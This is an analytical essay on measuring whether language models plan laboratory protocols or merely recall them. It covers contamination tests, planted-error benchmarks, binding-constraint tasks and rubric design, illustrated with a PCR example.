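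Copies of a test posted online usually keep the questions in the same order. A model that has trained on such a copy may find that order more probable than any other, even if it can't recite a single question. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this preference as evidence of leakage. The tester joins all the questions in their published order and obtains the model's probability for the whole text, then does the same for *m* random orders. The p-value is

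p = (1 + number of random orders more probable than the published one) / (*m* + 1)

If none of 99 random orders is more probable than the published one, p = 1/100 = 0.01. A result this extreme would occur only once in 100 tests if the model had never seen the file. With *m* shuffles, p can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence would need a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the questions into blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

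They tried both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on ten test sets. Both versions detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data, but neither detected the three that appeared once. In further runs, a set had to appear about four times to be detected. They found little evidence of leakage in the public models they examined.

The calculation is valid only if the questions are exchangeable, which means that every order was equally likely before the file was published. The steps of a protocol are not exchangeable, because the procedure itself makes some orders more likely. A model that has never seen the PCR protocol will still assign a higher probability to mixing before heating and heating before running the gel, because that is how PCR works. Applied to steps, the test would therefore indicate contamination for almost every protocol,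 including those that had never been published. It could work on a file of many protocols in random order, but not on one sorted alphabetically or by date.

A low p-value is among the strongest evidence of item leakage that an outsider can obtain. However, Oren and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect whether a model trained on the material behind a test, such as the Wikipedia articles used for a reading-comprehension test, so a high p-value does nothing to rule out source exposure. The method is also poorly suited to small protocol tests, since the smallest of the seven sets it detected had 544 questions and appeared 100 times in the training data.

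### Canary strings

Test writers can also use the canary strings in their files to check for leaks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests testing whether a model can reproduce the string. The tester gives the model the first part and asks for the rest. If the rest is eight random characters with 16 possible values each, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 16⁸, or about 1 in 4 billion.

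A match shows that the model trained on a page containing the string, which could be the test file or a discussion of the test that quotes the string. The absence of a match is weak evidence that the model did not train on the test questions, because the model may not have retained a string that appeared only once in its training data, or someone may have removed the string before reposting the questions.

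Source protocols don't contain canary strings, but many have a DOI, which is similar in being a nearly arbitrary sequence of characters. A model that can supply the DOI of an obscure protocol has therefore probably seen a page that cites it, but that page may have been only a reference list, without any of the protocol's steps.

### Comparing protocols from before and after the cutoff

A tester can compare how well the model answers questions about protocols published before and after its training cutoff. This does not check for memorised text. If the model does much better on the older protocols, it may have been exposed to them in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

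A second model can help to separate these explanations. Suppose that model A's training data end between two groups of 100 protocols, and model B's data extend past both:

| | Older protocols | Newer protocols | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Model B | 82% | 80% | 2 points |

If the newer protocols were simply harder, model B should have struggled with them too. The estimated effect of exposure on model A is 15 − 2 = 13 points. But with 100 protocols in each group, the margin of error is about 16 points if the four scores are independent, so the effect could be due to chance. The method also assumes that exposure helped model B equally with both groups, which is doubtful if the older protocols had more time to spread across the web.

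If there is no gap, the model gains little from having seen the particular protocols in the older group. It may still be relying on recall for the newer ones, because a protocol published last month for a routine procedure has hundreds of similar predecessors. The result also applies only to the model tested, since the next model's training data may include all 200 protocols. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also makes the general point that detection methods cannot certify that a test will stay clean.

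### What outsiders can do with closed models

Most risk assessments concern closed models, which outsiders can use only through a chat page or a programming interface. This rules out some of the checks:

| Check | What it requires | Can outsiders run it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | The data | No |
| Min-K% and question order | The probability of each token in a text the tester supplies | Seldom, as providers increasingly withhold this |
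| Completion, with or without the source's name | Written answers | Yes, though the model may refuse or reword the text |
| Canary string | Written answers and a string in the file | Yes |
| Before and after the cutoff | Written answers and the cutoff date | Yes, if the date is public |

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tried to find a substitute for the missing probabilities. Their method has the model predict one token of a document twice, first from the preceding text alone and then with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to improve predictions for an unfamiliar document, because they show the model what such documents look like, and to worsen them for a memorised one. The method checks 16 positions in each of 100 documents and counts how often the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse.

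On 11 open models, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95, though the unseen datasets were all newer, which may have made the task easier. It failed on five closed or very large models. To get a plain continuation, the tester has to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered conversationally 93% of the time, and the expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 were unclear. Lau and colleagues think that strong models already predict ordinary text so well that the extracts make little difference to their predictions. If so, the method will become less useful as models improve.

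Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on the model's written answers, where arbitrary detail is the most informative sign of memorisation. A developer also has the training data and the model's probabilities. It could search the training data for every source protocol in a test and publish the overlap, which would be more reliable than any of the statistical methods.

### Why a negative result does not exclude recall

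All the checks that look for a protocol's wording can miss a model that learned the protocol from a paraphrase. Evidence on how much paraphrasing weakens these checks is mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that Min-K% works well on exact copies and deteriorates on paraphrases. However, when Shi, Ajith and colleagues paraphrased their Wikipedia articles, the AUC of Min-K% fell by no more than 0.02. The dates of the events in the articles may explain the small drop, since a paraphrased article about an event in 2023 is still about 2023.

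Wei and colleagues tested whether models can learn from paraphrases by training them on many rewordings of invented biographies, then asking for personal details given only the name. For biographies with many copies, the larger model answered more accurately when trained on rewordings than on exact copies. But a model trained on reworded exam questions could not answer the originals. A common protocol is probably more like a biography, because it consists of facts attached to a name, and its many versions resemble the rewordings.

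A model could therefore have learned from a hundred handouts that this kind of PCR uses 55 °C and 30 cycles. It would fail the completion test and miss the 115 volts, but still answer every question from memory. Its answer of 55 °C would not show that it was remembering, because a good planner would choose the same temperature. To find out whether the model can do more than remember, testers have to change the protocol and see whether the answer changes with it.

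## Altered protocols and planted errors

Altering a published protocol produces a text that probably wasn't in a model's training data. In the PCR example with the 72 °C step cut to 5 seconds, a model can't explain the missing band by reciting the published protocol, because that protocol works. The model can explain the result by calculating from Taq's speed that in 5 seconds the enzyme adds only about 80 of the 1,000 bases it has to copy.

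A test that uses a planted error like this one is also easier to grade than a test that asks for a written protocol, because the tester knows where the error is and how to correct it, and nobody has to run the experiment. But the tester must be right that the change would spoil the result and that the original contained no other serious mistake.

### Finding the error by comparison

A serious flaw in this method is that a model can find the error by comparing the altered protocol with the original, which it may remember or find in a search. It can then offer the original value as the correction without understanding why the altered value is wrong. Testers alter protocols to prevent models from relying on recall, but this method gives higher scores to models that remember the originals better.

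The model doesn't need to have memorized this particular protocol, since near copies also make 5 seconds look wrong, whatever the enzyme. Experienced biologists also notice odd values, which is a useful habit except when the odd value is correct. Some fast enzymes can copy 1,000 base pairs in 5 seconds, and a model that only checks for unusual numbers would wrongly change a protocol that uses one of them.

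Asking the model to explain its answer is of limited help. PCR troubleshooting guides list "extension time too short" as a cause of a missing band, so a model can recall the explanation along with the number.

### ProtocolQA with and without answer options

Laurent and colleagues released ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI removed the answer options to make an open-response version, while Meta kept them and used 82 questions.

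The format makes a large difference to people's scores. The PhD scientists whose median score on OpenAI's version was 42% reached 54% by consensus. On the multiple-choice version, people do much better. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, which describes software that corrects protocols and turns them into instructions for laboratory machines and staff, give these scores for the 108 public questions:

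| | Correct answers, multiple choice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Humans | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% |

Removing the answer options therefore seems to lower experts' scores by 25 to 37 points, although different people took the two versions. A model that scored 60% would be well below people on the multiple-choice version but above the expert consensus on OpenAI's version. Anyone comparing companies' results on "ProtocolQA" has to check which version each company used.

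The best models now score about the same as people on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 4 points, but that could be chance, since the margin of error with 108 questions is about 7 points. Part of the lead also comes from answering more often, since the test allows people and models to decline questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98% of the questions and got 85% of those right, while people answered 91% and got 87% of those right.

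Models and people with equal scores may still have solved the questions in different ways. A biologist who has never read the source protocol has to work out what is wrong, while a model that has read it may be able to compare the altered version with the original. The questions have also been online long enough to be in the training data of models released in 2026. The rise from GPT-4o's 53% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% could reflect better reasoning, training on the source protocols, training on the questions, or some combination.

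In ProtocolQA2, Laurent and colleagues dropped the answer options too. They chose longer and more complex protocols. For some questions, the model has to find the error in the protocol's published form, such as a PDF. Each prompt tells the model to name only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, and a long enough list is likely to include the right one.

These changes made the test much harder. On every group of tasks that appears in both LAB-Bench and its successor, including protocol troubleshooting, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic tasks, and the experts' scores on ProtocolQA suggest that removing the multiple-choice options could account for much of it. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much memorization had inflated the old scores.

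### Decoys in BioLP-bench

Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024) makes it less useful for a model to compare a protocol with the published original. Ivanov introduced numerous changes that would leave each protocol working and one that would make it fail, which the model has to find. If a protocol contains four harmless changes and one harmful one, a model that only compares it with the original finds five differences and has a one-in-five chance of choosing correctly. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols, so there is no published original to compare them with.

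In August 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 had beaten the human baseline on BioLP-bench, while OpenAI reported that gpt-oss was still below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. The difference may simply be that Grok 4 was the better model. The two baselines also come from different people answering different questions, so beating experts on one test doesn't show how a model would compare with them on the other. If anything, BioLP-bench is probably harder for a model that relies on memory, because it includes decoys, so Grok 4's result is slightly better evidence of understanding than the same margin on ProtocolQA would be.

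### True or false in BioProBench

Liu and colleagues made a much larger collection of planted errors for BioProBench. The model receives one step of a protocol, with a short description of its purpose and of the steps before and after it, and must judge whether the step is valid. One sample step is to resuspend cell pellets in 10 mL of culture medium, and the correct answer is "False". Almost equal numbers of the altered steps have a changed reagent, parameter or operation.

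The ten models tested in the January 2026 version of the paper classified between 56% and 65% of the steps correctly. If half of the steps are unaltered, as the item counts suggest, guessing would give 50%. A model that could reliably compare the steps with remembered originals would have scored far higher, so such comparison can't have played much part in these results.

Liu and colleagues then gave the same task to their retrieval agent, ProAgent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 81.9%, compared with 59.27% for the baseline. As with ProAgent's other results, part of the gain may have come from finding the source protocols.

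The F1 scores need careful interpretation because a program that calls every step invalid would score higher than the baseline on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid steps. The program would find all the errors, and half of the steps it flagged would be invalid, so its F1 score would be 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

Liu and colleagues also asked models to explain why a step was wrong. Another language model checked whether each explanation matched the actual error, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts on 94% of 200 cases. Models often gave the right verdict for an invalid reason. This pattern would be expected if models detect unusual values without having learned what those values do, but also if they guess.

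### Changed numbers in the supplied text

Liu and colleagues changed numerical values in the text accompanying their multiple-choice questions to test whether memorisation explained the models' scores. Performance remained stable, and they conclude that the models reasoned from the supplied text rather than relying on memorisation.

Whether this follows depends on how the changed numbers affect the answer. In a sample question from the benchmark, the experimenter places a 100 µL droplet containing nematodes (tiny worms) on a coated glass slide, and the model has to choose whether the worms need 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes to settle. The answer is 30. If a tester changes the droplet to 110 µL, the answer is presumably still 30. A model that has memorized the protocol will still choose it, because the rest of the sentence is distinctive enough to identify the source, so recall would produce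 a stable score.

The tester might instead change a number that is itself the answer and leave it in the text. For example, the prompt might contain the PCR protocol with the 72 °C step changed from 60 seconds to 90, and the question might be how long that step lasts. The model only has to copy the number from the prompt. A correct answer shows that it follows the prompt over its memory, which is useful in a laboratory assistant, but doesn't show what it would do without the protocol in front of it.

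The check tests for memory only if the change alters the correct answer without giving it away. For example, the tester could change the length of the target from 1,000 to 3,000 base pairs, leave the time at 72 °C blank, and offer 1 minute and 3 minutes among the options. A model that recites the original protocol will choose 1 minute rather than the 3 minutes it would reach by planning. A stable score on many such questions would be strong evidence against recall.

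The nematode question also raises a doubt about the unaltered test. It's hard to see how a model could work out from the sentence that the worms need 30 minutes rather than 20 or 40. If many questions are like this, the best model's 70% accuracy may itself be a sign of recall, or at least of familiarity with the values laboratories usually choose.

### Harmless alterations as a control

To find out whether a model only compares, testers need harmless alterations, which change the protocol but leave it working. A model that understands the procedure should accept these changes, and one that compares the text with the original should flag them. For the PCR protocol, a tester could use the following changes:

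| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 72 °C step in each cycle: 1 minute to 5 seconds | Fails, because Taq can't finish the copies |
| 55 °C step in each cycle: 55 °C to 65 °C | Fails, because the primers no longer attach properly |
| Final hold at 72 °C: 5 minutes to 10 minutes | Works |
| Volume loaded on the gel: 5 µL to 7 µL | Works |
| Taq replaced by a fast enzyme, and 1 minute shortened to 5 seconds | Works, if the enzyme can copy 1,000 bases in that time |

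The harmless changes should be as noticeable as the harmful ones. If every harmful change were large and every harmless one small, a model could pass by flagging large changes. Here, doubling the final hold does no harm, while raising one temperature by 10 degrees ruins the reaction. The last change is the hardest to judge because it includes the same 5 seconds that makes the reaction fail with Taq.

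Unaltered protocols can't replace this control. They expose a model that flags everything, but a model that compares each protocol with the original will find no difference and correctly accept it.

An invented example shows how much the control matters. Suppose that two models look at the same harmful and harmless changes. The comparer flags whatever differs from the protocol it remembers, and the reasoner tries to work out what each change would do. A common measure from psychology, called d′ ("d-prime"), expresses how well each one distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones:

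d′ = z(share of harmful changes flagged) − z(share of harmless changes flagged)

Here z(*p*) is the value, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a proportion *p* of a standard normal distribution falls. A model that flags both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, however many it flags.

| | Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparer | 90% | 85% | 1.282 − 1.036 ≈ 0.25 |
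| Reasoner | 80% | 15% | 0.842 − (−1.036) ≈ 1.88 |

A test with only harmful changes would rank the comparer first, by 90% to 80%. Including harmless changes shows that the comparer is barely better than chance at telling which changes matter. Even a test with 50 changes of each kind would clearly distinguish the two models, with margins of error of about 0.6 either way.

Real models probably fall between the two, comparing a protocol with its source where they have memorized the source and reasoning where they haven't. Testers could check for this by calculating d′ separately for widely copied and obscure protocols. A model that flags many more harmless changes in the widely copied protocols than in the obscure ones is probably comparing them with memorized text.

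Rewording a protocol can also serve as a control. Li and colleagues had five biologists design rewrites that preserve a protocol's meaning: reordering its content, replacing words, adding context, changing its structure and converting units. They made 500 rewrites of 50 protocols to check whether their software interpreted each version the same way. Testers could use the same kinds of rewrite in an error-finding test. A model that called a protocol faulty because 1 minute had become 60 seconds would be reacting to the wording and not to the procedure.

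### How often models flag correct protocols

False alarms are a real problem for current models. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, tested several models on 2,649 short protocols, about half of them with planted errors, and trained a model of their own, also called BioPRM, for the task. Their results give these values of d′:

| | Faulty protocols flagged | Correct protocols flagged | d′ |
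|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| GPT-6-luna | 75.2% | 42.8% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| BioPRM | 79.6% | 9.4% | 2.15 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-luna found far more errors than Qwen3.8-flash-next, but Claude Sonnet 5 also flagged half of the correct protocols. Counting only the errors found ignores these false alarms, and the F1 score only partly corrects for them. A version of Med-PRM, a model for checking medical reasoning, flagged over 99% of both correct and flawed protocols and still got an F1 score of 66%, slightly higher than GPT-6-luna's 65%.

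The false alarms also show that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-luna were not consistently comparing the protocols with versions they remembered. The correct protocols came from published collections, so a model that did this would have accepted them. However, Shao and colleagues had converted each step into separate fields for the action, objects and parameters, which could have made familiar protocols harder to recognise.

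These figures can't show how the models would treat harmless alterations, since the correct protocols were not altered versions of others. In their labelling, Shao and colleagues rightly don't count a difference from the reference as an error in itself. But they trained BioPRM partly on pairs of a correct protocol and a copy with one changed field, and rewarded it for giving the changed step a higher error score. If the pairs had also included harmless changes, the model would have had to learn which differences matter. Without them, it may have learned in part to recognise signs of artificial editing, such as a value that doesn't fit the style of the surrounding text.

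### Kinds of planted error

Li and colleagues built their own test from four kinds of alteration. They made 500 test items of each kind, and the model has to identify the kind of error and repair it. Two language models rated each repair from 0 to 2, and Li and colleagues converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100. The table adds a PCR example of each kind and shows the results for Claude Opus 5, which had the highest averages among the language models tested on their own:

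| Alteration | PCR example | Kind identified | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a parameter or reagent | 5 seconds at 72 °C instead of 1 minute | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Deleting a critical step | No heating cycles between mixing and the gel | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Making two steps inconsistent | Mix 25 µL, then load 50 µL on the gel | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Making an instruction ambiguous | "Hold at 72 °C for a suitable time" | 47.4% | 25.3 |

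The four kinds of error differ in how much remembering the original protocol helps. An attentive reader can find the inconsistent volumes without knowing the protocol or what PCR is. Replacements and deletions are easy to find by comparison with the original, but a biologist can also find them by thinking through the procedure. Memory helps most with the ambiguous instruction. A planner can see that a time is missing but may choose a different one from the published protocol, while a model that remembers the text can restore the original value.

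Every model had its lowest repair scores on ambiguous instructions, which models that relied heavily on remembered originals should have been good at repairing. Claude Opus 5 also usually recognised that a step had been deleted but was much worse at restoring it. These results are some evidence that the models didn't remember the protocols in detail. They aren't conclusive, because a model may have failed to notice a vague instruction, or have sensibly asked for the missing value and lost points for not supplying it.

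Li and colleagues generated about 4,000 candidate items and kept 2,400, including 400 for training. Biologists with doctorates reviewed a fifth of the test items to confirm that the planted error was a real defect and that nothing else had changed. Eight experts rescored 30% of the models' answers, and their average scores differed by less than 2 points from those the language models had given.

But each protocol contains exactly one error, and the test has no intact or harmlessly altered protocols as controls. It therefore doesn't penalize a model that always reports an error. The high false-alarm rates that Shao and colleagues found suggest that some models would score worse if the test included such controls.

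### Keeping each source protocol on one side of the split

Researchers who train a system on planted errors have to make sure the training items don't reveal the test answers. Splitting the items at random isn't enough. Suppose one item is the PCR protocol with 5 seconds at 72 °C, and another is the same protocol without its heating cycles. If the training set includes the first item and its correction, the system has been trained on the complete original and can find the missing cycles in the second item by comparison.

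Li and colleagues prevented this by assigning each source protocol to either the training or the test set, along with all the items made from it. One protocol could supply up to four items, one for each kind of error. Shao and colleagues split their data by the question that accompanies each protocol, so two questions about the same source could end up in different sets. BioPRM's d′ of 2.15 may therefore partly reflect comparison with protocols in its training data.

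Practice still helped when the training and test items came from separate protocols. Li and colleagues had their software, which uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, work through the 400 training items and store notes on how to find and repair such errors. With these notes, it identified the kind of error in 77.6% of test items, up from 66.9%, and its repair score rose from 46.9 to 54.0. It can't have taken the corrections to the test items from its notes, so it had learned something more general, probably some skill at finding errors and some familiarity with the test's four categories.

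Splitting by source controls only what the researchers add, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may already have read the public source protocols. Near copies can also end up on both sides of the split, because two versions of the same plasmid preparation count as different sources if they have different identifiers. The protocols came from SciRecipe, whose filter for near copies compares only titles.

### Errors already in the published text

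Some protocols contain mistakes that nobody planted. Li and colleagues collected 259 such protocols from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology whose teams post their protocols online. Experts looked for one clear error in each protocol and wrote a correction.

The public version of these protocols contains the error, so a model that has memorised it can't find the error by comparing the text with its memory. If anything, memory should make the error look normal. The model could still compare the text with a correct protocol for the same procedure from elsewhere.

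DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working without the extra software, did about as well on these errors as on the planted ones:

| | Planted errors | Errors already in iGEM protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error identified | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| Repair score | 35.9 | 39.5 |

A model that depended on remembered originals should have done much worse on the iGEM protocols. The model tested was somewhat worse at naming the kind of error but slightly better at repairing it, so there is little sign here that memory inflated the score on planted errors. The comparison is rough, because students' mistakes may be more obvious than planted ones, and the experts kept only those they could identify and correct with confidence. The mix of error types may also differ between the two sets, and some types are much harder than others.

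Natural errors are expensive to collect because specialists have to read many protocols to find suitable ones. Li and colleagues paid experts $10 for each iGEM protocol they kept. A test writer could spend less by using the faulty versions of protocols that their authors later corrected. But the corrected versions would usually be online too, so a model might have learned both.

Testers could also check their method by training one copy of an open model on the source protocols, leaving another copy unchanged, and giving both the altered versions. If the trained copy flags more of both the harmful and the harmless changes, it is comparing the altered versions with the originals. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) uses deliberately contaminated models to examine ways of repairing leaked benchmarks. Intensive training on the test questions raised accuracy by between 1.9% and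 78.7%, depending on the model and benchmark. Because this range is so wide, testers can't safely assume that a result for one model or one set of protocols applies to others.

### When an altered problem is also harder

Researchers in other fields have used similar alterations. Planning researchers at Arizona State University took a classic puzzle about stacking blocks and replaced terms such as "pick up" and "stack" with unrelated, misleading words. The logic was unchanged, so the same sequence of moves would solve both versions. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the renamed ones. Earlier language models had solved almost none of the renamed puzzles.

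The gap shows that the models depended on the familiar words, but they weren't necessarily recalling solutions. Misleading names would probably make people slower and more prone to mistakes too, because the solver has to keep track of what each word now means. The results are also two years old, and o1-preview was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

Milder changes can have almost no effect on scores. *MathConstruct* (2025), a test based on problems from mathematics competitions, had GPT-4o reword the problems and found that models scored about the same on both versions. The largest difference, for o1-mini, was 4.0 points with a margin of error of 3.6, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 models tested. This is good evidence that the models did not depend on the exact wording. They could still have recalled solutions to familiar problems,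 just as a biologist can recognise a plasmid preparation whoever wrote it up.

An alteration to a protocol can be so mild that a model still recognises the original, or so drastic that it tests something else. Renaming Taq "enzyme Q" and withholding its speed would block recall, but would also remove information a planner needs. If the tester supplied the speed in the prompt, the question would be fair but would no longer test whether the model knows how fast Taq works.

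A fall in a model's score after an alteration is evidence of recall only if the altered questions are no harder in themselves. As with old and new questions, testers can check this by giving both versions to biologists who haven't seen the source. Suppose the model's score falls from 80% to 60% and the biologists' score falls from 55% to 50%. The model's score has fallen by 15 points more than the biologists', and this excess may be due to recall. Percentages near the top or bottom of the scale are hard to compare, so the original questions shouldn't be so easy that nearly everyone gets them right.

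Planted errors also leave much of planning untested, however well the controls work. The tester supplies a nearly complete protocol, and the model only has to judge and repair it. The model never has to choose a method, order the steps or abandon a standard procedure that doesn't suit the circumstances.

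## New constraints that no published protocol meets

To test whether a model can depart from a standard procedure, the tester has to make that procedure unusable. A binding constraint does this by adding a condition to the task that the published protocol can't satisfy as it stands, such as a shortage of a reagent. A model that recites the protocol then gives a wrong answer. To succeed, it has to work out which steps the condition affects and what else must change with them. On the scale from recall to planning, this is adaptation under a constraint.

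### Writing the constraint

A tester can build a task of this kind in four steps:

1. Choose a published protocol that works as written.
2. Add a condition that it can't meet, and make sure that the task still has a good solution.
3. Search for published variants that meet the condition. If there is one, change the condition.
4. Write an unconstrained twin, which is the same request with the condition relaxed so that the published protocol works again.

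For the PCR example, the most obvious conditions fail at the third step. A one-hour limit on the PCR machine rules out the original programme, but many web pages describe quick PCR. Taking the machine away altogether also fails, because scientists once did PCR by moving the tubes between water baths by hand, and descriptions of this are easy to find.

A shortage makes a better test if the numbers are awkward. Suppose a biologist has four plasmid samples and needs a fifth tube without DNA as a control. She has only 22 µL of the 2× master mix and can't get more. She must load 5 µL of each product on the gel and keep at least 2 µL for later. Her smallest pipette is inaccurate below 1 µL.

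The published protocol uses 12.5 µL of master mix per tube, or 62.5 µL for five, so it's out of the question. Many laboratories run smaller reactions of 10 µL, but five of these would still need 25 µL of master mix. Reactions of 5 µL would fit the supply and leave nothing to keep after the gel. Since master mix makes up half of each reaction, the volume *V* of a reaction in µL has to satisfy

5 + 2 ≤ *V* ≤ 2 × 22 / 5

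which puts it between 7 and 8.8 µL. A reaction of 8 µL would do, but it needs only 0.4 µL of each primer, which the pipette can't measure. The biologist therefore has to prepare one mixture for all the tubes: 22 µL of master mix, 2.2 µL of each primer and 12.1 µL of water. She puts 7 µL of this in each tube and adds 1 µL of plasmid, or of water for the control. About 3.5 µL of the mixture is left over to cover losses. The temperatures and times can stay as they are.

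The twin is the same request with 70 µL of master mix instead of 22 µL. With that volume, the published protocol works unchanged. The two prompts differ only in that number, so a difference in the model's answers can't come from the wording.

The tester also has to rule out easy solutions. If the task didn't fix the amount for the gel, a sensible biologist would run 5 µL reactions and load only 3 µL. That would be a good answer, but also an ordinary small-volume protocol that the model could have recalled.

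No search can prove that a variant doesn't exist, since someone may have described 8 µL reactions, for example, in a thesis. It helps to search for the condition as well as the name of the procedure, and to check suppliers' manuals and troubleshooting pages. Pasting the whole task into an online chatbot is risky because the text could end up in a later model's training data.

### What the twin adds

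Suppose that a model attempts 50 such pairs, with these invented results:

| | Constrained task right | Constrained task wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Twin right | 30 | 14 |
| Twin wrong | 2 | 4 |

The model scores 88% on the twins and 64% on the constrained tasks. Its 32 successes on the constrained tasks are the evidence of planning. In 14 of the 18 failures it got the twin right, so it could handle the ordinary procedure but not the adaptation. In the other 4 it got the twin wrong too, so it probably lacked some basic knowledge of the method. If the constraints made no difference, the 16 pairs with only one right answer should split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would be about 1 in 240.

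As with altered protocols, the lower score may only mean that the constrained tasks are harder, so the wrong answers are more informative than the score. An answer that calls for 12.5 µL of master mix per tube is probably a standard protocol repeated without accounting for the shortage. If the answer uses 8 µL reactions but doesn't account for the pipette, the model attempted to plan and made a mistake.

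### Tasks from changes that scientists made

Constraints that a tester invents may differ from those that come up in laboratories. *BenchBench-Protocol* avoids this by starting from changes that scientists made to published protocols in their own work. It comes from Benchling, whose software biologists use to plan and record experiments. Singhal, a co-founder of Benchling, explains in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* why such changes are routine. Scientists rarely get a new technique to work straight from the published text. They have to adjust it to their instruments, substitute reagents they already have, and tune times and concentrations by trial and error.

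The team compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had modified on Benchling. From each difference, it wrote a question and the points that a good answer should cover. At least two reviewers, each with a relevant PhD and three years' experience as a scientist, rated every task, and the team kept only those with high ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy of the scoring criteria and overall quality. This left 149 tasks from 96 published protocols. Protein work, cell culture and molecular biology account for more than half of them.

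The prompt includes the published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist would ask it. The model may search the web and answers in its own words. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion. The criteria have different weights, so the score is

score = Σ (weight × points) / Σ (weight × 2)

Each model attempted every task ten times. The table shows its average score, its expected score if someone always picked the best of the ten attempts, and the share of attempts that scored zero because the model refused or produced an unusable format:

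| | Average | Best of ten | Refused or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% | 7.1% |

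Claude Opus 5's lead is far too large to be chance, but the lower rankings depend partly on formatting. GLM 5.2 would average about 42% if only its usable answers were counted, which would move it from eighth place to fifth.

The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse at judging which approach an expert would consider best. Singhal describes some typical mistakes, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't. Published protocols seldom warn against this kind of mistake, so remembering more of them might not help much.

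### Why supplying the source matters

In an error-finding test, the original protocol is almost the answer. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* raises this problem for ProtocolQA, since anyone with harmful intentions could look up the correct public version, which makes it unclear what the test measures. With a binding constraint, the tester can give the model the original protocol, so a model that memorised it in training has no advantage over one reading it for the first time. In the PCR task, either model would still have to find the 8 µL solution.

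Memory still gives a model some advantages. A model trained on hundreds of related protocols can pick substitutions that usually work, and its training data may include the same adaptation. Every model also has web access and might find the adaptation there. The scientists' modified versions were on Benchling and not in the public collections, but a scientist may later have published the same change in the methods section of an article. Even so, a high score on BenchBench-Protocol is better evidence of planning than the same score on a test where the model has to supply or restore the published text.

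The tasks seem safe from leakage for now. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) list BenchBench-Protocol as having a public report but no public tasks. Their own test, *K-Bench*, uses requests that scientists had sent to an AI service. They also observe that both tests lack a clean answer key, as a trade-off for being closer to real scientific work.

BenchBench-Protocol still tests more than adaptation. Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure. Another 38 are mainly about checking a plan, 35 about interpreting a result, 29 about finding out why something went wrong, and 23 about deciding what to record. The rest involve calculations or follow-up experiments. Some changes may also have been unnecessary, because a scientist may alter a protocol that would have worked as written. The benchmark also has no matching tasks without the constraints, so one can't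 tell from a low score whether a model failed at the adaptation or at the underlying biology.

### Whether the rubric rewards one laboratory's choice

A rubric built from what one scientist did may take points from people who would have done something else. Suppose the biologist with 22 µL of master mix chose 8 µL reactions, and a test writer turned her notes into these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Points for an answer with 7.5 µL reactions |
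|---|---|---|
| Reduces the volume so that the master mix is enough | 3 | 2 |
| Prepares one mixture for all the tubes | 2 | 2 |
| Uses 8 µL reactions | 1 | 0 |

An answer with 7.5 µL reactions would be just as good, but it would score (3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 2), or 83%. It would lose points only on the last criterion, which reflects a habit rather than a requirement.

Benchling is aware of the problem, since Singhal lists separating "idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning" among the things the company has had to learn. The reviewers rated the scientific accuracy of every rubric, so they probably removed the worst cases. But a criterion can be accurate and still leave out a good alternative, and a reviewer who has just read the laboratory's solution may not think of another.

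The best check would be to score other scientists on the same questions, but BenchBench-Protocol has no such expert baseline. Claude Opus 5's 59.2% would be close to expert level if experienced biologists averaged 65%, and much of the missing credit would then reflect differences in taste. The same score would be seriously below expert level if they averaged 95%.

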